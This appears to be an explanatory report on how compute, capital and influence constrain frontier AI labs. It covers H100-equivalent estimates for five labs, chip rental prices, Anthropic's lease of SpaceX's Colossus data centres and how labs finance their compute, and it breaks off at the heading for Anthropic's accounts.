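# Compute, capital and influence as constraints on frontier AI labs

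## What frontier labs need: compute, capital and influence

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger firms, and SpaceXAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX. The research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), judged that these five had the most computing power of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers because they build competitive models with fewer chips.

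Frontier labs are limited by how much computing power they can get, how much money they can raise, and how much influence they have with governments, business partners and each other. They also need skilled staff and data, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside computing power as inputs to building a model.

### Compute

Compute is the computing power of the AI chips that a lab can use, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owns an enormous number of chips, but DeepMind gets only some of them, because Google rents many out and needs others for its older products.

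A model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network predicts its data well. A training run is the computation that produces a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the lab. Research compute covers everything that does not serve customers, both the training runs and the many experiments that come before them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

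Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip rather than in number of chips. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed overstates how well some chips perform at inference, which also depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI has since built a separate index of inference capacity that accounts for both.

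Labs seldom disclose which chips they have. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centres instead, and gigawatts of capacity have become a second, rougher measure of compute. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $10–15 billion a year. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so two labs with the same power supply can have quite different amounts of compute. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or roughly half a million per gigawatt in 2023 and 0.9 million in 2025.

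Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute policy, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a larger network can capture more of the patterns in its data, but it needs more data to learn them, and processing that data takes more compute. Bengio and colleagues credit larger training runs with most of the past decade's advances. More recent gains have come from training models to reason in steps and letting them work longer on each problem, which also uses compute every time someone asks a question.

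Returns to compute diminish. Amodei told Patel that they are log-linear, meaning that multiplying compute by the same factor always brings the same improvement, so going from 100 units to 200 helps about as much as going from one to two. In his stylised example, a lab already spends $50 billion a year on training. Another $20 billion would give it only 1.4 times the compute, and he thought the money might do more good in serving customers or hiring engineers. He was defending his company against the charge that it bought too little compute. Compute also does not guarantee a good model. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), cautions that the five labs with the most compute are not necessarily the leaders in quality.

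Frontier labs must divide limited computing time between serving customers and research. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces a 2025 statement in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek said it ran its models for users on all its machines by day, when demand peaked, and moved some of them to research and training at night. The switch is not always so easy, since training a model and running a fast agent make different demands on hardware, as OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, noted in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026). OpenAI has designed a chip for inference alone and plans to start installing it by the end of 2026. A lab with many such chips would presumably find it harder to switch them to research. Better software can free capacity for other work by making models cheaper to serve. OpenAI cut that cost by 20 per cent, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

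### Capital and influence

Capital here means the money a lab can spend or credibly promise, from customers, investors or lenders. The promise matters as much as the cash because labs contract for capacity long before they use it. Other companies can make a lab's promise more credible. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $35 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom conditionally backs much of this debt in case Anthropic stops paying.

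Influence means a lab's ability to affect what governments, partners and rivals do, and also its dependence on their goodwill. It has no standard measure, and outsiders mostly see it in the terms a lab gets. Anthropic, for instance, rents a large data centre from SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the revised prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, reports that SpaceX can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, which it can give from January 2027. Although Anthropic had the money to get the chips, keeping them depends partly on a rival.

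### How each resource brings in the others

OpenAI calls the process a flywheel. In Friar's (2026) *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, compute makes better models possible, better models bring more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. The loop below adds influence.

1. The lab commits money to compute. Amodei gives a lead time of one to two years for building or reserving a data centre, so the order rests on a guess about demand well into the future.
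2. When the chips are running, researchers use them for experiments and then for a training run.
3. The lab sells access to the new model. If the model is good, revenue rises, and so does the lab's standing: investors want shares, chip makers and cloud companies want the contract, and officials want to use the model or at least to be consulted about it.
4. Revenue and standing together make it easier to raise money, to get a place in the queue for chips and electricity, and to obtain permits. The lab places a larger order.

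Amodei argues that a lab must divide its compute between training and serving customers. A lab that used all of it for training would have no revenue, and so could not raise money or sign contracts for next year's chips. But without training, its model would soon be outdated and it would lose its customers.

Friar's evidence for the loop is that OpenAI's compute and revenue grew together. Between 2023 and 2025, compute went from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, and annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Three years of figures from the company's own finance chief cannot show whether compute drove revenue or the reverse, and Anthropic's figures fit the pattern less well. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026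 was fourteen times that of a year before, while the cost of serving customers rose only 135 per cent. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, which explains only a little of that gap. Better models, higher prices or more efficient serving could explain the rest. So compute probably raises revenue through research at least as much as by letting a lab serve more customers. The effect of revenue on compute is easier to see. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April alone it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google.

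The loop can break at several points, most commonly when compute is delivered late. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab whose capacity is late must limit usage, put off new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic has done at least two of these. In March 2026 some of its heaviest users were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, and its revised prospectus puts spending on short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, at $5 billion for a single quarter.

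Weak demand hurts a lab because it must still pay for the compute it has contracted to buy. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes cloud companies much of what it has promised them however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Amodei illustrated the danger to Patel using Anthropic's own revenue, which was about $10 billion a year on an annualised basis at the start of 2026. If revenue grew tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Even fivefold growth each year would bring revenue to only $250 billion.

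A lab can lose computing capacity because a supplier's funding fails. The revised prospectus lists $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry rights to terminate. Anthropic could lose some of that capacity if a data-centre builder's loan fell through. The big cloud companies also face funding risks. Their AI spending already takes up most of their operating profits, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing fast after 2026.

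Governments can stop the loop at almost any step by refusing a permit, restricting a model's sale or blocking access to chips. DeepSeek served its 2025 models on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. The United States tightened those rules in October 2023 to bar the H800 too, a restriction DeepSeek could not overcome by raising more money.

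### When a constraint binds

Labs would like more of all these resources, but a constraint is binding only if having more of the resource would change what the lab does, such as by training a larger model, keeping a product open or accepting customers it now turns away. If the lab would do the same things for less money, the constraint is costly but not binding.

The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026. For labs that paid it and carried on with their plans, the increase only added to costs. OpenAI, however, shut Sora, its video generator, and Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* attributes that decision to a need to move compute elsewhere. If that is right, compute was a binding constraint, since more of it might have kept Sora open. The same article describes companies that could not buy enough compute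 even if they were willing to spend irresponsibly. In April, Fortune's *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (2026) reported that the shortage had reached Nvidia, which designs the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Some of this shortage is by choice. Heim observes that AI companies have preferred to ration use so that everyone gets some, rather than raise prices until demand fell to what they could serve. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but still had to ration its users in the spring and rent compute from a competitor, so it seems to have been short of chips rather than money. Its compute commitments are far larger than its cash, however. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, and Williams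 (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover spending on that scale. When Patel asked Amodei why he did not order far more compute, he answered that the world could not produce it, and also that being a year early would ruin the company. Capital, or the fear of running out of it, can therefore limit what a lab orders, which can leave the lab short of chips two years later.

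Compute can be the binding constraint on a lab that has plenty of capital. Suppose a lab has $50 billion in cash and 400,000 H100-equivalents, half serving customers and half doing research, and every supplier is sold out for the next twelve months. Customer demand then rises by half, so serving everyone would take 300,000 H100-equivalents. The lab must either move 100,000 from research, halving its research compute, or turn customers away. Another $10 billion would not help that year because there is no compute to buy, but another 100,000 H100-equivalents would let the lab serve every customer without cutting research.

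Suppose next that another company offers to give up 100,000 of its own rented chips for three times the normal price. The lab can afford this, so it can solve what looked like a binding shortage of compute by paying more. Or suppose that the chips are already in a finished data centre, but a regulator has not yet approved its connection to the grid. Money wouldn't help, but good relations with the regulator might bring the approval forward by months. Meanwhile, the lab still has to decide how many chips to order for the following year, and that decision depends heavily on its $50 billion and its guess about what customers will want.

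## Who has enough computing power to train frontier models

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Anthropic and Meta Superintelligence Labs were some way behind, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. The ranking comes from estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch AI inferred most of the figures from indirect evidence, so the margins of error are wide. The table gives median estimates in H100-equivalents, with the range in which Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident the 2025 figure lies.

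| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and an estimate of the lab's share |
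| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

Most of the 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which describes the method for each lab. It also gives an estimate of 635,000 for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's power figures, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9, are the only such series from any of the five labs. Before converting them into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI has to account for the possibility that they include electricity for cooling as well as for computing. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they cover only the computing equipment. If they cover whole buildings, the power available for computing is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI allows for this, for rounding and for possible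 errors in OpenAI's own total, and its median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.95 gigawatts.

The estimate also depends on which chips use that power, because newer chips do much more computation with the same electricity. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling six weeks to six months earlier, which allows time for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so a gigawatt of GB200s is worth about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mix averages roughly 0.89 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and multiplying that by 1.95 gigawatts gives the 1.74 million in the table.

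The estimates based on power can be checked against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the prices of the time, its rate of spending at the end of that year would have rented about 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is about 506,000, nearly a third higher than the estimate from power. Both methods probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could increase the totals by as much as a quarter.

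The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a larger gap. However, Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so more than a million H100-equivalents in total is believable.

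Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google and Meta have, but not how many go to their frontier labs. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35 per cent of Google Cloud's half and 57 per cent of the rest, or 46 per cent overall. That gives the 1.58 million in the table, but the overall share could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds.

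Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram, which is very lucrative. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab gets between 33 and 80 per cent of the company's working chips, and calls this range "vibe-sy". With guesswork like this in the estimates, OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind could easily be an artefact, though its lead over Anthropic is much more certain.

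These figures are a year old, and nobody has published a comparable set for the end of 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use in mid-2026, but its parent has since rented more of its chips to other companies.

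Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, in one of the largest known training runs of the time. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If that growth continued, a run of the same length in mid-2026 would take roughly 250,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Each of the five labs had that many at the end of 2025, but a single run would have used about half of SpaceXAI's total. A lab also needs compute to serve customers and to run experiments, which usually take more than the final run. To stay at the frontier, it probably needs several times what its largest training run uses.

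### Renting and owning

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, which lets them grow faster than they could by building their own data centers. A lab that rents doesn't have to pay for the chips in advance or find a site with a grid connection, and it can use several suppliers at once. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. But the rent includes the supplier's profit, and the supplier may want the chips back. And when a cloud company runs a lab's models for the cloud company's customers, the lab may not be able to move that capacity to research.

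Owning chips is cheaper than renting them, at least for Google. It designs most of its own chips and pays no margin to a cloud company, so Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than half as much as comparable Nvidia chips rented from a cloud. But a lab inside a larger company depends on its parent's priorities, much as OpenAI depends on its suppliers. DeepMind has to compete for Google's chips with advertising, search and paying cloud customers, including Anthropic. Meta's lab also competes with the rest of its company for resources. In early 2025, Meta expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its core business rather than generative AI. Later that year, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the frontier lab more compute per researcher than any competitor.

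According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*, Anthropic was in early talks in September 2026 to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a data-centre developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud companies.

### Anthropic and Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI, now SpaceXAI, built to train its Grok models. It holds about 230,000 Nvidia chips, with the combined computing power of about 280,000 H100s. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, a year's rent would be more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

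Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, writes that it had begun counting usage more heavily against subscribers' limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europe and America were both at work. This moved some demand to quieter hours, but demand was growing too fast for this to be enough.

SpaceX's reasons are less clear. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. Both problems are serious for a training run spread over several sites, since the chips must keep exchanging results, but they presumably mattered less to Anthropic, which could use the site by itself. Alderson adds that SpaceX was about to go public and that rent would improve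 its accounts. He suspects that financial engineering, a real shortage of compute and SpaceX's skill at building data centres all played a part.

The companies soon enlarged the deal. In late May Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described it as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the rent was due to reach about $3.1 billion a month by October, at full delivery. Either company can give notice on one of the two agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March, so the first could end in early April and the second at the end of May.

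A rival that rents chips to a lab could take them back just when the lab needs them most. Anthropic would struggle to replace them quickly. It expects only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable capacity in its prospectus by the end of September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue if Anthropic left. 字母榜's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and had overtaken the United States government as its largest customer. According to an unconfirmed report in November, Anthropic would leave by the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the compute back, but that he expected Anthropic to want more.

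SpaceXAI has most clearly lost out on compute. In mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of them in Colossus 1. Google was due to start renting another 110,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month from October. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and told engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. Owning the chips did not guarantee the lab its compute, because once Anthropic and Google were willing to pay this much, every chip SpaceXAI used cost SpaceX a lot in lost rent.

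Other labs' parent companies face the same choice. Google already rents chips to Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) suggests that Meta has considered doing the same.

### What holds up new capacity

New computing capacity needs chips, memory, electricity and a building, and whichever is ready last determines when it can start running. An AI chip contains a processor and stacks of very fast memory, which the manufacturer joins in a difficult step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. More processor factories would therefore not have increased output much that year.

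Some buyers also get far more chips than others. According to 字母榜, the bank Nomura estimates that Elon Musk's SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026 and will take 20 to 40 per cent of Nvidia's flagship server racks in 2027. If so, many labs will have to rent the newest chips from SpaceX.

Finished chips then have to be assembled into servers and installed. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later said it had cut this to weeks. New designs can take longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, even after the cloud companies had received the servers.

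Electricity has become scarce enough that data-centre developers are building their own power stations. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres, enough to power 65 per cent of American homes. Utilities and others are building another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, largely because of data centres. Some of the planned 177 gigawatts will surely never be built, but developers would be unlikely to pay for private power stations if they could rely on getting a grid connection in time.

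The Colossus sites in Memphis show how quickly a builder can add capacity once it has a site and power. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 were running in September 2024 and the next 100,000 by about February 2025. At Colossus 2, the first 110,000 were running by October 2025 and the next 110,000 by April 2026. The second stage at each site therefore came five or six months after the first, while Amodei allows one to two years for building or reserving a data centre.

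Signing a contract with a cloud company doesn't avoid the wait either. A $14.2 billion deal between Meta and CoreWeave was reported in September 2025, but Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was using at most a third of the eventual capacity in early 2026. This wait is why labs were so anxious in the spring of 2026. Several told Semafor that they might have bought too little, because they had underestimated demand or failed to secure power, chips or leases in time. By then, about all they could do for that year was outbid each other for existing capacity.

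### Rental prices

In August 2025 a three-year rental cost about $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, according to surveys by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Rental prices then rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Google's contract with SpaceX comes to about $11.50 per chip-hour. That is more than three times the August 2025 rental price of a GB200, although SpaceX mostly rents on short contracts, which tend to be more expensive.

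By November, rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips were falling. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis report, says that SpaceX cut the rent for small groups of these chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and the cut brought their price to about what Anthropic and Google paid. Ornn, a price tracker that records actual deals, found that the rent for the B200 had fallen 9 per cent from its peak in early November, to $9.07 an hour, and the rent for the B300 had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October, to $10.87.

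A few days later The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news report on that article, says that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. One buyer, the head of the start-up Featherless AI, said he had paid 20 per cent less than October's average. On 3 December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented.

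Prices for small rentals have clearly fallen, though the size of the fall depends on the contract. It is less clear whether frontier labs can now get all the compute they want. Musk says that only groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer have become cheaper, while some large, tightly connected clusters cost more than before. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his claim that SpaceX's average price is still rising. As the seller, Musk has an incentive to say so, but large training runs do need tightly connected clusters, and the recorded price falls at SpaceX are for small ones.

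The reported causes of the chip glut also have different implications for labs' access to compute. One is a new American export order that left chips unsold in the United States. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free more capacity for American labs, at least for a while. Another reported cause is that delays in building data centres have reduced orders for chips. Chips can therefore go unsold while labs still lack working capacity, because servers need buildings and power. Higher borrowing costs have also cut demand, which suggests that capital has become the tighter limit for some buyers.

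Anthropic has decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, according to the SemiAnalysis report. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, below the current market price of $6.53. Anthropic may expect to have enough compute, but it is equally possible that newer chips are on the way and the H200, an older model, is no longer worth renting.

### Who is shut out

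Cheaper small clusters should help newer labs most, but a newcomer still needs a lot of money. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds its own models, rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 18,000 Blackwell chips, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024, but less than a twentieth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A well-funded start-up can therefore train a serious model, but it would struggle to match the largest runs of 2026 and would have little computing power left for experiments.

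Chinese labs face legal limits as well as financial ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two leading Chinese developers, combined. American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and may widen, because American labs will soon have data centres with millions of chips each. The longer term is harder to predict because China may catch up in chipmaking. For now, Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud companies, although Parekh reports that both routes are closing.

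Most countries have no frontier lab. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier models, and that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that a small or middle-sized country can realistically run models on its own computers and decide how to use them and what data to give them, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. Such a country therefore depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. When American officials restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone.

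### Can labs with less compute keep up?

A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might still stay close behind them if it used that compute better, and DeepSeek is the usual example. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, an earlier reasoning model that R1 resembled, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The essay argues that methods that save compute for every lab equally don't narrow the gap, so smaller labs catch up only through methods that help them more than they help the leaders.

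It is not clear that inventing better methods lets labs with less compute catch up. A shortage of compute may push a small lab to take risks on efficient designs, while a large lab may be reluctant to commit an enormous training run to an untested idea. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions save more of it as models get bigger. The largest labs can also pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic offer junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, have come from labs with plenty of compute.

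Copying other labs' methods is more promising. After OpenAI released o1, several labs had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Yet even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and by then the leaders would have moved on. Large labs also copy small ones, especially those that publish their work. And copying does not seem to replace research, since labs such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

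Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably helps followers most. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into another model takes only about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller distilled models perform worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. The essay's guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

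The lag between models is another way to test this. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Many of these open-weight models come from Chinese labs with little compute. If frontier training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the compute and no other advantage should be about a year and a half behind. To trail by only four months, these labs would have to get about six times as much from each chip as that estimate assumes. The calculation is crude, since the tenfold gap is in a few companies' total spending on compute and their training runs may differ by less. But it agrees with the essay's guess and makes the catching-up argument look fairly strong for average performance.

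The gap can be much larger on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. One test was whether models could use 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers to take full control of that software. K3 never succeeded, while the best closed models succeeded with about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. These tests also measure only skill at cyber-attacks, and K3 may be closer in other areas.

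Followers also depend on what the leaders decide to sell. A lab can distil only from a model it can use, and the companies with the most compute could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Smaller labs would then have to distil from older models or find the compute to make the same advances themselves.

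## How labs pay for computing power

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more money than they have made, as Ortutay noted in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). They therefore have to pay for most of their computing with money from investors, lenders, suppliers or a parent company.

Much more is known about Anthropic's finances than about OpenAI's. Anthropic had to file accounts with the American securities regulator before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private. Most of Anthropic's figures therefore come from filings, for which the company is legally answerable. Journalists reported most of OpenAI's figures after getting them from people who had seen the company's numbers.

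### What each source of money demands

Revenue is the cheapest funding a lab can get, since the lab gives up no shares and owes no interest. But the lab has to use chips to earn it, and competitors push prices down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

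Private investors buy shares, or notes that later convert into shares, at a price they negotiate with the lab. They want the lab to become more valuable, and they can refuse to invest if they dislike the price or distrust the accounts. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026.

A public share sale reaches many more investors, but the lab must publish its results every quarter, and its shareholders can sell on any trading day. Shareholders usually get votes too, but Anthropic gave away little control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the board. Business partners that own shares mainly hold a class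 without votes.

Lenders want interest and repayment but don't share in a lab's success, so they care mostly about whether it might fail. Anthropic owed only $6.2 billion when it listed, but other companies borrow on its behalf. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) contrasts the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not yet started. Its landlords pay for the buildings and chips with money they can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

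The chip-buying debt that Broadcom backs works similarly. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were finding lenders in mid-2026 for a company created for the deal. That company would own the chips and lease them to Anthropic, so the debt would reportedly stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can draw on their parent companies' advertising profits instead of raising money from outside investors, but they have to persuade those companies not to spend the money elsewhere. SpaceXAI's parent raised about $75 billion in a share sale in June 2026 and now also earns rent from competing labs.

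Suppliers invest in labs partly to win their business. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are turning into non-voting shares. It also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon's accounts also include a credit line for Anthropic that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

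### Anthropic's accounts

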